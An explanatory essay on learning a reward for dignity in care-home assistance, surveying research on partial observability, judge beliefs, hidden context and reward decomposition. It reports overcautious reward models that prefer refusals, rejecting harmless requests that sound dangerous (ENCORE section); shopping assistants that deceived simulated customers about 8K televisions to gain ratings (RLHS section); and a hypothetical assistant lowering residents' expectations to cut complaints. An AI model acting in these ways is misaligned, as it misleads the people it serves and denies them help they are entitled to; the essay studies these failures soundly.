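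According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), however, even an assistant whose values match a person's perfectly can have reasons to interfere with what that person observes, for the person's own benefit. For instance, a resident might not want an account of her humiliation in a log that the whole shift reads. Requiring the assistant to always disclose as much as possible would protect the judge from deception but reduce the resident's privacy.

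### Allowing for what the judge believes

The judge's choices do not always reveal her values, even when her beliefs are known. A blank log entry might follow a bath that went well or one that humiliated a resident who told nobody. Suppose the judge thinks 20% of blank entries hide a humiliation. Her choices reveal only the average value she gives to a blank entry, which is 0.8 times the value of a good bath plus 0.2 times the value of a hidden humiliation. If this average is 0.6, she could value a good bath at 1 and a hidden humiliation at −1. She could also value them at 0.5 and 1, which would rank a hidden humiliation above a good bath.

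Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. They show that the judge's choices determine the true values, up to a constant, only when the ambiguity is zero. Assumptions about value can reduce it. For example, designers might assume that a humiliation is equally bad whether or not anyone logs it. If the judge values a logged humiliation at −1, then an unlogged one is also worth −1, and a good bath must be worth 1. A system that counted only atrocities reported in the news as bad would violate this assumption.

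The researchers tested the idea on two software installation tasks with a simulated judge, using four combinations of settings. Standard training chose a suboptimal action in all four. Training that allowed for the judge's beliefs chose the best action in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. They also prove that without ambiguity, small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the values inferred from her choices.

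People rarely form beliefs about whole courses of events, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw. In their example, a judge reads four pieces of code and misses a flaw in one of them. Because the judge thinks none of the code is flawed, the feedback is consistent with any value for flaws, including a positive one. Adding one piece in which the judge notices a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though the judge still misses the other flaw. The same reasoning suggests that a dataset about dignity should include some cases of unmistakable humiliation, because a model might learn nothing about humiliation from thousands of examples of ordinary baths alone.

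The result depends on knowing what the judge believed about every case. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that such methods need hand-specified beliefs, which do not carry over to open-ended tasks. Giving advice about care is open-ended because residents and staff can say almost anything.

It also matters how closely the judge reads. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the options are nearly equal from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. In the model, the log-odds of a choice are

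default tendency + attention × true difference

Suppose one of two long descriptions mentions, in its ninth line, that the carer discussed a resident's incontinence in front of her neighbour. If the true difference is 4 but attention is only 0.1, the log-odds of preferring the better response are 0.4, so raters prefer it about 60% of the time. A trivial difference of 0.4 with full attention gives the same result. More comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases, because choices depend only on the product of attention and difference. Reducing attention to a tenth also increases the number of comparisons needed to find out which response is better by a factor of about 100.

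Uneven attention can also create circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xing found more of these than chance would explain in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, although they can have other causes. In a separate set of perceptual comparisons, response times gave information about the size of a difference that was missing from the choices alone. Designers could record how long nurses take to decide, but judging care may not work like judging images. Moving the incontinence remark to the first line would be a more direct test of uneven attention.

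The logging calculation also gave the learner the true rates, which an assistant in a care home would not have. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that must estimate hidden states from a history of observations. Two residents may both be quiet today, one because she is content and the other because a carer mocked her yesterday. A reward model that receives only today's observation must give them the same score, while one that tracks their histories can tell them apart. Collecting more comparisons shrinks the part of the paper's error bound due to limited preference data, but not the part due to a wrong model of the hidden state. The bound assumes, roughly, that the effects of past states fade quickly, which may be false if one humiliation affects a resident for months.

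### Comparing the sources of evidence

Onlookers such as nurses are the easiest source to collect from, because they can judge thousands of cases, including invented ones. They can also report wrongs the resident may never learn of, such as remarks staff made about her in the corridor. But they have to infer her feelings, and staff who have worked under policy B for years may no longer notice anything wrong with it.

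The resident knows her own feelings and standards best, but she depends on the people she would be complaining about. If the carer who washes her asks whether she felt respected, her answer partly reflects what she thinks is safe to say. The wording of the question also matters. One questionnaire used in social care separates how people feel about needing help from how they feel about the way others help them.

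A person's view may also change once she knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. When the customers rated a conversation as soon as it ended, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. One assistant claimed that televisions met a customer's requirement for 8K resolution when none did. When the customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, both satisfaction and true value rose. The assistants trained on hindsight feedback also did better in a study with human participants.

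This is good evidence for asking residents again the next day, but shopping is an easier case. Anyone can check a television's resolution, whereas a resident looking back on her bath has only her memory and her sense of what she minded. Some facts also stay hidden. Wentworth gives the example of paying to have your name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If someone removed the plaque before launch, you might never find out. A resident might likewise never find out about gossip in the corridor.

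Behaviour may be the only evidence from a resident who cannot speak. She might pull away, refuse her next bath or relax when a particular carer goes off shift. These signs can also have other causes, such as pain or a cold room, but comparisons help to exclude some of them. If she resists one carer and accepts another in the same room at the same time of day, cold is an unlikely explanation. Pain is still possible, because one carer's handling may hurt her more.

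Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgments based on full observation, which are harder to get, with many easier ones based on partial observation. In the care home, nurses could supply most of the comparisons while an outsider privately interviewed a random sample of residents. If 27 of 100 residents under policy B described a humiliation and the log recorded 6 per 100, staff would be logging at most about 22% of cases. This is far below the 60% at which B would match A, so the interviews would be enough to choose between the policies even if some residents kept quiet.

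### When people stop complaining

Private interviews are less reliable if people have adapted to poor treatment. Suppose that after a year under policy B, 30% of residents still feel humiliated, but they complain so rarely that only a twentieth of cases reach the log, which now shows 1.5%. A judge who corrects this with the old logging rate of one fifth gets 7.5%, which is lower than A's 10%, so she now picks B. Her correction is no longer right because the policy changed how people report.

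Some of these residents still mind but have given up complaining. An interviewer they trust might find this out. Others have stopped minding. Philosophers call preferences shaped by poor options adaptive preferences. A resident who once found it degrading to be washed with the door open may sincerely say a year later that it doesn't bother her. Whether the home still violates her dignity depends on the theory. If a violation means humiliation by her own standards, it may have ended. On Barclay's account it continues, because staff still deny her the equal status they would give to someone who could walk out. Designers can't settle this disagreement by interviewing residents, so they have to choose a theory before they decide whose reports to trust.

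Not every contented resident is a victim of adaptation. Many people dread help with washing and then find that they don't mind it, and overruling them would take away some of the control that dignity is supposed to include. One way to investigate a preference is to check the beliefs behind it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which inaccurate folk theories shaped students' educational preferences, and correcting the theories changed the preferences. A resident who accepts an open door because she thinks every care home works that way might answer differently once she learns that they don't. Staff could also close the door for two weeks and ask her which she prefers. If she still doesn't care, there is much less reason to discount her answer.

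Training on residents' reports could lead an assistant to exploit this weakness. An assistant rewarded for few complaints could do equally well by improving the baths or by lowering what residents expect from them, for instance by telling new arrivals that nobody at the home gets to choose. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system should not increase the factual errors on which people's preferences depend, which would rule out this tactic. The constraint would not cover a resident who knows all the facts, including that other homes close the door, but has lowered her expectations because she cannot move to one.

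## Learning dignity from overall judgments

The most direct way to use the nurses' judgments is to treat dignity as a single quality. Developers collect thousands of overall judgments on pairs of responses and use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model that gives each response one score. The training data has no separate labels for control, privacy or respectful treatment.

The reward model is usually a language model that converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The model can still score dignity as more than a weighted sum of its parts, because the embedding can also represent combinations of parts, such as having both a choice of when to wash and privacy while washing.

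The main advantage of learning dignity from overall judgments is that nobody has to agree on a list of its parts, so the designers don't have to choose between Killmister, Barclay and Macklin. Sun and van der Schaar point out that developers have long relied on human behaviour when they couldn't write down a goal. The designers of ALVINN, an early self-driving system, had it imitate human drivers because good driving is hard to express as a reward. Overall judgments, made as simple comparisons, are also easier to collect than ratings of several separate aspects, as Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*.

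A single score can also capture considerations that a list would miss. A nurse might prefer a response because the resident gets dressed in her own clothes afterwards, instead of whatever came back from the home's laundry. If the designers forgot about clothes, a sum of their three parts may not reflect this preference. A flexible model can also learn interactions between the parts from enough examples, without anyone having to specify them.

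### Why a perfect fit leaves the reason open

Suppose the care home takes its examples from its best and worst carers. The best ask the resident when she would like to wash, wait for her answer and speak politely. The worst curtly announce that it is bath time. So in every training pair, the response that gives the resident control is also the courteous one. Suppose each response scores 1 or 0 for control and 1 or 0 for courtesy, and nurses choose the better response 88% of the time.

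Three reward models fit these choices equally well. One scores responses as 2 × control, another as 2 × courtesy, and a third as control + courtesy. In each model, the two options' scores differ by 2, so all three give the higher-scoring option a 0.88 probability of being chosen.

The models disagree when a carer offers control without courtesy, or the reverse. Suppose one carer says brusquely, "Fine, wash when you like." Another says, "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but it's time for your bath," and carries on regardless. The model that scores only control predicts that nurses will choose the brusque carer with probability 0.88. The model that scores only courtesy predicts 0.12, and the model that scores both predicts 0.50. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the training data perfectly, including a weight of 5 on control and −3 on courtesy, which penalises courtesy.

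Collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. The usual check, measuring accuracy on pairs held out from training, wouldn't help either, because those pairs contain the same correlation. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in code released with an earlier method. The code presented preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. Held-out accuracy was about 98%, but it fell to about 59% when both had the same format.

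When the data fit two explanations equally well, other aspects of the training determine which one the model learns. Developers often add a penalty on the squares of the weights. If the weights on control and courtesy must add up to 2, this penalty is smallest when both are 1. The model would then split the credit evenly, for a reason that has nothing to do with the nurses. A neural network may instead rely on whichever feature is easier to detect. That is probably courtesy, which is visible in the wording, while control depends on what the carer does after the resident answers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a person cares about size but a reward model reaches zero training error by relying on colour. The paper's remedy is to collect rationales along with the choices.

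Colour is a spurious feature, so a model should ignore it. To do this, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that determine the true reward from factors such as length and style, which should not affect the score. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) gives conditions under which a model can discard an unwanted attribute while keeping everything else relevant to people's preferences. These methods suit the stray brackets but not courtesy, which is part of respectful treatment. A model that ignored courtesy would score a contemptuous carer as highly as a kind one. The designers need the model to give courtesy its own weight and none of the weight that belongs to control.

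All three models would be harmless in a home where control and courtesy always went together, since they would rank every response the same way. But developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses. Polite wording takes no effort, while giving a resident control may mean changing the rota. Training on the courtesy score would not reward the assistant for recommending that change if polite wording alone earned the top score.

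### What comparisons can identify

The theory is more encouraging than this example suggests. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards can be distinguished using unlimited data of different kinds. In their setting, each step in a sequence of events has a reward, and later rewards count for less. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and cover every possible sequence, including short fragments, the data determine the reward for every step that can occur.

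If people compare only complete sequences, their choices determine the total value of each sequence, up to a constant, but not how that value is divided among the steps. For example, a nurse's comparisons of complete baths don't show whether the value arises when the carer asks the resident what she wants or when the carer acts on the answer. This rarely matters, because redividing the value in any way consistent with people's choices never changes which course of action is best.

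The theorems assume that people compare every possible pair, but the nurses in the care home never saw a case of control without courtesy. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about using a learned reward in a new setting. If that setting contains situations very different from those the training could reach, the reward isn't guaranteed to be right in those situations and depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

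Inconsistent choices are useful because they show how far apart two responses score. If 88% of choices favour one response, the gap in scores is 2, and if 73% do, the gap is 1. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order, which isn't enough for an assistant that must take risks. Suppose nurses always rank an evening wash above a quick basin wash, and the basin wash above a forced bath. The assistant is considering a way of persuading the resident that leads to the evening wash 70% of the time and to a forced bath 30% of the time. The ranking doesn't show whether this gamble is better than the basin wash.

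Designers could ask the nurses about the gamble directly. If the nurses find it exactly as good as the basin, then the basin is worth 0.7 on a scale where the forced bath is 0 and the evening wash is 1. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles determine the value of complete sequences up to an added constant and the choice of scale. This result assumes that people weigh probabilities consistently, just as the result about noisy choices assumes that their errors follow the formula. Skalse and colleagues accept that real data probably violate such assumptions.

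The control and courtesy example needs only a few new kinds of comparison. The table gives the probability that each model assigns to the first option. It adds a fourth model, which values control and courtesy only when they occur together.

| First option against second | 2 × control | 2 × courtesy | Control + courtesy | 2 × control × courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both against neither | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
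| Control only against courtesy only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both against courtesy only | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The second row separates the original three models, and so does the third, where both carers are courteous but only one gives the resident control. Neither separates all four, because the second doesn't distinguish adding the parts from needing both, and the third doesn't distinguish needing both from caring only about control. The two rows together identify the right model. A hundred choices of each kind would probably be enough, since chance would usually move the observed shares by only about 5 percentage points.

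Ties are useful evidence about which features matter. If nurses split evenly between two responses that differ only in courtesy, courtesy doesn't matter to them in that case. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a simulation that constructs variants like these by keeping the features that matter in a winning response and redrawing the spurious ones from a bank of 10,000 others. The researchers know which features are spurious in a simulation, but somebody would have to decide that in the care home.

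This weakens the claim that overall judgments need no list of parts. The nurses still make one judgment per pair, and they don't have to agree on what dignity consists of. But a designer must have thought of both control and courtesy to write a pair that separates them. Collecting cases from many homes is a partial alternative, because some homes have charming staff who never ask residents anything and others have blunt staff who let residents do as they like. These differences would break some correlations that no designer had noticed, but not those that exist in every home. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity that remains within any one of them.

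### When judges mean different things by dignity

So far we have assumed that the nurses share one conception of dignity. If instead half of them care only about control and half only about courtesy, they will choose the brusque carer over the charming one about 50% of the time, the average of the two groups' rates of 88% and 12%. A group of nurses who all weigh control and courtesy equally would give the same result, so we can no longer use this comparison to determine the reasons for their choices.

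The third row of the table hardly helps to tell the divided group from the united one. The divided group would choose the first option 69% of the time and the united group 73%, so it would take roughly 500 choices to distinguish them. Recording who made each choice works much better. If every nurse judged 20 pairs that set control against courtesy, nurses who care about control would choose it about 18 times, those who care about courtesy would choose it about twice, and those who weigh the two equally would choose it about 10 times.

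Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include a nurse's conception of dignity and information she has that the model isn't given. They prove that if training pairs are drawn uniformly at random, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by the average share of comparisons each wins against the others.

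Nurses might disagree about how to care for a resident who has refused several baths. Sixty percent might think dignity is mostly about control, so they rank waiting until she asks to wash first, offering a private wash this evening second and offering a shared bathroom last. The other 40% might think going unwashed would humiliate her by her own standards, so they rank the private wash first, the shared bathroom second and waiting last.

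| Response | Against waiting | Against private wash | Against shared bathroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until she asks | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Offer a private wash | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Offer the shared bathroom | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most nurses prefer waiting to either alternative, but the private wash has the highest average win rate, so the reward model scores it highest. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for the private wash, 0 for waiting and −1.24 for the shared bathroom. The model then predicts that 58% of nurses will prefer the private wash to waiting, but only 40% do. Waiting would have scored highest if the designers had left out the shared bathroom, so the assistant's advice depends on the inclusion of an option that hardly anyone recommends.

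*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates this to a long-known flaw in Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one. The paper also notes that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of responses and changes while developers collect data about it. The exact result above may therefore not hold in a real dataset, but the dependence on which responses people compare is still a concern.

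Nobody chose this way of settling the disagreement, though the private wash may well be the better answer, and a majority isn't always right about dignity. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the method gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour waiting falsely claimed to prefer the shared bathroom to the private wash, the averages would become 60% for waiting, 50% for the shared bathroom and 40% for the private wash. Waiting would rank first, as they wanted, but the reward model would also learn that most nurses prefer less privacy.

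Pooling also hides how much is at stake for a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an admissions assistant, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices makes the assistant mention the grants less often. Most users benefit slightly, while the few who need the information may not learn how to afford college. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average value across users, so a large loss to a few people could outweigh a small gain to many. But one person's rating of 8 would have to mean the same as another's, which is hard to establish for humiliation.

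The researchers propose estimating a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others had judged whether the answers avoided assisting with harmful requests. Their method detected the conflict between the two standards without knowing which raters had used which. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores also made the model much less likely to prefer answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. In a care home, an assistant could consult a person before advising staff when the range is wide.

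Pairwise choices may reveal only part of that range. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if the scores for each response follow a bell curve, pairwise choices cannot determine both the average and the spread of those scores. Asking whether each response meets two fixed standards, which for dignity might be "acceptable" and "good", does determine both. These questions would also show when both responses in a pair are unacceptable, which comparisons alone cannot. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) finds that pairwise choices also can't establish whether people who like one response tend to like another, but asking people to pick the best of three can.

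Detecting disagreement doesn't determine whose view should count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of methods for representing different people's values, shows that a model can match overall preferences while misrepresenting each group. In its hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall share of 50% exactly.

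### Looking for the parts afterwards

If a reward model has learned about control and privacy from overall judgments, developers might be able to extract these parts of dignity after training and check how much weight each one gets, without having chosen the parts in advance. Two recent methods are designed to do something similar, but both use ordinary chatbot conversations and neither is aimed at dignity.

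Luo and colleagues call their method Decomposed Reward Models. For each of about 550,000 pairs of responses, some judged by people and some by GPT models, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction can serve as a separate reward model. The smaller of their two main models, a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters, gives 2,048 directions, of which they tested the first 100.

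Some directions matched recognisable qualities. On test pairs about humour, one direction chose the right response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a conventional single score. The researchers picked the best of 100 directions after seeing the results, which inflates the accuracy, but luck can't explain a figure this high. With around 80 test pairs, the best of 100 random guessers would typically reach about 64%.

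They also combined the directions to suit a particular quality, using only five labelled examples to set the weights. The directions that predicted those examples best got the most weight. The table shows average accuracy over five qualities, including humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness.

| Method | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, no examples | 71.4% | 84.4% |
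| Random directions, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Random directions, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Directions from the decomposition | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The decomposition did best on both models. The fairest comparison is with random directions, because the single score had no examples to adapt to. On the smaller model, one set of random directions achieved most of the gain, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having many directions and a few examples for choosing among them, rather than from finding the components of people's preferences.

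If raters had made the opposite choice in every pair, the analysis would have found the same directions, because reversing every difference doesn't change how the differences vary. The directions therefore describe how responses differ, and the labelled examples supply most of the information about what people want. Some of that information may come from the embeddings, since both models in the table were already reward models.

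The method would fail on the care home's original data. Control and courtesy always rise together there, so all the variation they produce lies along one direction, and the method cannot separate them. Even with better data, the analysis requires directions at right angles, and the parts of dignity may not be arranged that way in an embedding. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not inspect each direction by hand and that their method does not control what the directions mean.

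Eldagla and colleagues asked a different question, which is whether a reward model can separate what people share from how they differ. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, learns a small set of directions, V, that everyone shares. Each person's weights on these directions have two components, a population term w and a personal deviation d:

score for one person = embedding · V(w + d)

If nurses held different conceptions of dignity, their deviations should reflect those differences. For example, a nurse who cared mostly about control would have a positive deviation on any direction that represented control.

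The researchers first tested the method on 60 invented users with known preferences. Each user's own direction predicted that user's choices about 40 percentage points better than another user's direction did. The researchers then used two datasets that record who made each choice. From PRISM, which covers people from 75 countries, they used 1,029 participants with a median of 15 held-out pairs each. From Community Alignment, a five-country study, they used 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each.

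On the real data, the personal deviations did not reliably improve predictions. Removing them from the Community Alignment model changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When the researchers learned deviations for new users from 5 to 50 choices each, the predictions were never better than when they assumed that the new user was like everyone else. However, the shared direction predicted choices about 3 points better than the original reward model.

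People may still disagree. When the researchers planted an artificial disagreement in the PRISM embeddings, the method found it, so strong differences of that form would probably have shown up. The method could have missed weaker differences, and it would have missed any that the embeddings don't represent as a direction. It also matched only about half of the invented users to their own preferences. Chat data may also contain less of this disagreement than choices about dementia and bathing would.

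Their results on interpretation matter more for dignity. The individual directions in V have no fixed meaning, because many sets of directions give identical scores once the weights are adjusted. For example, a score of 2 × control equals (control + courtesy) + (control − courtesy). One analyst could report that the model contains a direction for control, while another could report that the same model contains one direction for general good treatment and one for the trade-off between control and courtesy.

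Even the shared direction, which doesn't have this problem, was hard to determine. When the researchers split the users into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the two sets of response scores had a correlation of 0.92, but the directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two models can therefore give responses similar scores while differing in the internal direction that a developer would inspect.

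Directions are also hard to name reliably. To find a direction for "confidence", the researchers had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in confidence, then averaged the differences between their embeddings. They repeated this for six concepts with a second language model and the same instructions. For "repetition", the two directions were partly opposite, although both sets of text looked correct. A direction labelled "privacy" might also depend on which model wrote the examples.

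Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component that predicts choices well may not correspond to a stable value or to any real group of people. They recommend checking whether it reappears in different samples of the data, works on new questions, and predicts more than simple descriptions or a few earlier answers would. They also want people to confirm any label researchers give it.

Suppose developers found a component that seemed to represent control. They could refit it using judgments from a different half of the nurses, then test it on the case of the resident who left a note about evening baths. They could compare it with a crude rule that rewards any response containing a question. They could also show nurses the responses that score highest and lowest on the component and ask how they differ, without suggesting an answer. If every high-scoring response were both courteous and respectful of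 the resident's choice, the nurses couldn't tell which quality the component represented.

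## Naming the parts first and learning their weights

Designers who can't tell which part of dignity a model has learned could name the parts before training. They could ask nurses which of two responses gives the resident more control, which gives her more privacy and which treats her with more respect, and train a separate scoring model on the answers to each question. Overall judgments would then be needed only to learn how much each part counts.

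### Scoring the parts, then weighing them

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the approach formally. An alignment function scores each option by how far it promotes one named value. The set of these functions, one per value, is called a grounding function because it gives the names a meaning in a particular setting. A person's value system is her overall ranking of the options. The learner first infers the alignment functions from comparisons of options on one value at a time. It then uses the person's overall choices to infer an aggregation function, which combines the scores to reproduce her ranking. The method assumes that this function is a weighted sum with fixed, nonnegative weights.

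In the paper's example, a driver chooses between a short route through a city centre and a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though she cares more about efficiency and the city route is more efficient.

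The weights also depend on the units. If sustainability were scored on a scale ten times larger, the same driver's weight on it would be a tenth as large. So a finding that nurses weigh control twice as heavily as privacy means little without a definition of one point on each scale.

Setting those units requires knowing more than which option is better on each part. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* with a small example that also works for baths. Suppose a nurse ranks three options. Her favourite lets the resident choose her bath time but uses a shared bathroom, so it scores 1 on control and 0 on privacy. Her second choice imposes a time but uses a private bathroom, so it scores 0 on control and 1 on privacy. She ranks a compromise last. If the compromise scores 0.3 on both parts, weights of 0.6 on control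 and 0.4 on privacy give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match her ranking.

If the compromise scores 0.3 on control and 0.7 on privacy, no weights can produce her ranking. Her first choice beats her second only if control weighs more than privacy, and her second beats the compromise only if privacy weighs more than control. The order of the three options on each value is the same in both sets of scores, so asking only "which is more private?" cannot show which set is right.

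The 2026 method deals with this by asking experts to rate how much better one option is than another on the value in question, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie. If a chain of such comparisons links all the options, they determine each part's scores up to an added constant, which doesn't affect how any weighted sum ranks the options. The 2025 method keeps the simple question and learns the part scores and weights together, so that people's overall choices help to set the scale.

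Both methods assume that somebody has already listed the relevant values and that people understand each value in a similar way, even if they weigh it differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people's understandings can differ, since fairness can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal workload to another. They think a shared understanding is more common in medicine, for values such as autonomy, but the care home example gives some reason for doubt. The resident left a note about evening baths before her stroke. One nurse may think that following the note gives her control, while another may think only her present wishes count. A method with a single control score can only represent their different choices as different weights, so it would wrongly show one nurse as caring less about control when the two disagree about what control is.

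### Simulated firefighters and Swiss train passengers

The 2026 paper tested its method only in simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning building balanced professionalism (following safe practice) against proximity (saving people at almost any risk). The learner saw 10,000 graded comparisons for each value and then the behaviour of firefighters with six different sets of weights. It recovered every weight to within about 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of the firefighters' preferences between courses of action. The simulated firefighters chose by a weighted sum, as the algorithm assumes, so this result shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold.

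The 2025 paper used real choices from a Swiss survey that asked 388 people to choose between two train routes, nine times each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided the choices. They built the comparisons for each value from the timetable, without asking passengers which route was more comfortable. A shorter trip always counted as more time-efficient, and a route with fewer changes and more frequent trains always counted as more comfortable.

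Several trained models gave all the passengers the same weights, and the more strictly a model kept to the named values, the worse it matched people's choices.

| Training method | Choices matched | Agreement with the comparisons on each value |
|---|---|---|
| Part scores first, weights afterwards | 75.0% | 100% |
| Both together, with priority to the part scores | 80.7% | 100% |
| Both together, without enforcing that priority | 89.5% | 64% for time, 90% for cost, 95% for comfort |
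| Single score with no named values | 96.4% | About 50% or less |

Some of the single score's lead may come from its flexible model memorising the passengers' choices. But a gap of 16 points or more suggests that the three named values, added together, leave out much of why people picked their trains. The researchers draw a similar conclusion and present their method as a compromise between accuracy and explanation.

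More strangely, the model in the second row put 99% of the weight on comfort. The researchers had left comfort undefined in the 28% of choices where one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. They suspect that the model learned to score comfort in these cases by whatever predicted the passengers' choices. Its perfect agreement with the comfort comparisons could not reveal this, because those comparisons didn't cover these cases. "Respectful treatment" is at least as vague as comfort, so a model could easily count reasons that belong to control or privacy as part of it.

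Dividing the passengers into three groups with different weights raised the match to 84.5%. The largest group, of about 262 people, still cared almost only about comfort. About 88 gave most weight to time, and about 38 to cost. The algorithm was not given the purpose of anyone's trip, yet business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost group. This is the study's best evidence that named weights can correspond to something real about people.

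### Scores from altered texts

Naming the parts does not separate them if they always occur together in the data. In the care home that took its examples from its best and worst carers, a nurse would pick the best carer's response both when asked which gives more control and when asked which is more courteous. The "control" and "courtesy" datasets would then contain the same pairs with the same answers, so identical training would produce identical scoring models.

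*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by generating the missing cases. It uses 19 attributes. Nine concern style, such as politeness and directness, and ten are values from a well-known psychological theory, such as benevolence and security. A large language model rewrote online comments at several levels of one attribute, with the aim of keeping everything else the same. A small model for each attribute then learned to tell which of two versions had more of it. In the care home, the large model might add courtesy but no control by changing "It's time for your bath" to "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but it's time for your bath". It might also produce "Wash when you like", which gives the resident control without much courtesy.

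The main model then learned to predict which of two comments earned more net upvotes in a given Reddit community. It used all 19 attribute models, with weights that varied by community and comment. This is more flexible than fixed weights and could represent a nurse whose trade-off between control and privacy depends on whether the carer is contemptuous. The table gives average accuracy over 45 communities.

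| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single score | 80.9% |
| Single score, with information about when people posted | 83.7% |
| The same, with attribute scores added to the text | 84.0% |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that PrefPalette beats GPT-4o by 46.6%, but this is a relative improvement over a general chatbot that had 57.9% accuracy and no training on the task. PrefPalette's gain over the second-row model, which isolates the effect of the attributes, is 1.2 percentage points. Every model did much worse on comments from a later period, with PrefPalette at 69.3% and the second-row model at 68.0%.

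PrefPalette's weights describe the communities plausibly. Verbosity has a high weight in a forum where historians answer questions, and supportiveness has one in a forum for people with abusive parents. However, the model combines the attribute information with its own representation of the comment, so its predictions don't have to depend on the named attributes. Training also withholds the attribute models more and more often, so that the finished system can run without them. A high weight on empathy therefore shows that the empathy model was useful during training, but not that the finished system bases its predictions on empathy.

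The method also relies on the rewriting model to change one attribute without changing the others. That is hard to guarantee. Eldagla and colleagues found that two language models given the same instructions could produce partly opposite versions of a concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the attribute dimensions directly with human annotators. For dignity, nurses could at least check a sample of rewritten responses and discard those where adding courtesy also changed how much say the resident had.

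### Scores from written rules

A rubric lists each part of the value as a written standard, and a person or a language model scores responses against it. The training reward is some combination of the scores. A rubric for the care home might include "The response lets the resident decide whether and when to wash" and "The response does not expose the resident to anyone who doesn't need to be there".

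In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rewards of this kind with single-score reward models. They had a large language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses against each of ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping people. They then trained a smaller model to predict all ten ratings and combined its predictions into one reward. The comparison covers two base models, and the figures are accuracy on a benchmark of safety questions where the better response is known.

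| Reward model | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 66.6% | 72.4% |
| Single score, starting from an existing reward model | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Ten rules, ENCORE weights | 88.5% | 83.1% |

The weakest single-score model had learned to prefer refusals almost always. It was right 99% of the time on dangerous-looking requests that a chatbot should refuse, but only 14% of the time on harmless requests that sound dangerous. With ENCORE's weights, the ten-rule model was right 98% and 72% of the time, respectively. A reward model for dignity might learn the same sort of spurious feature.

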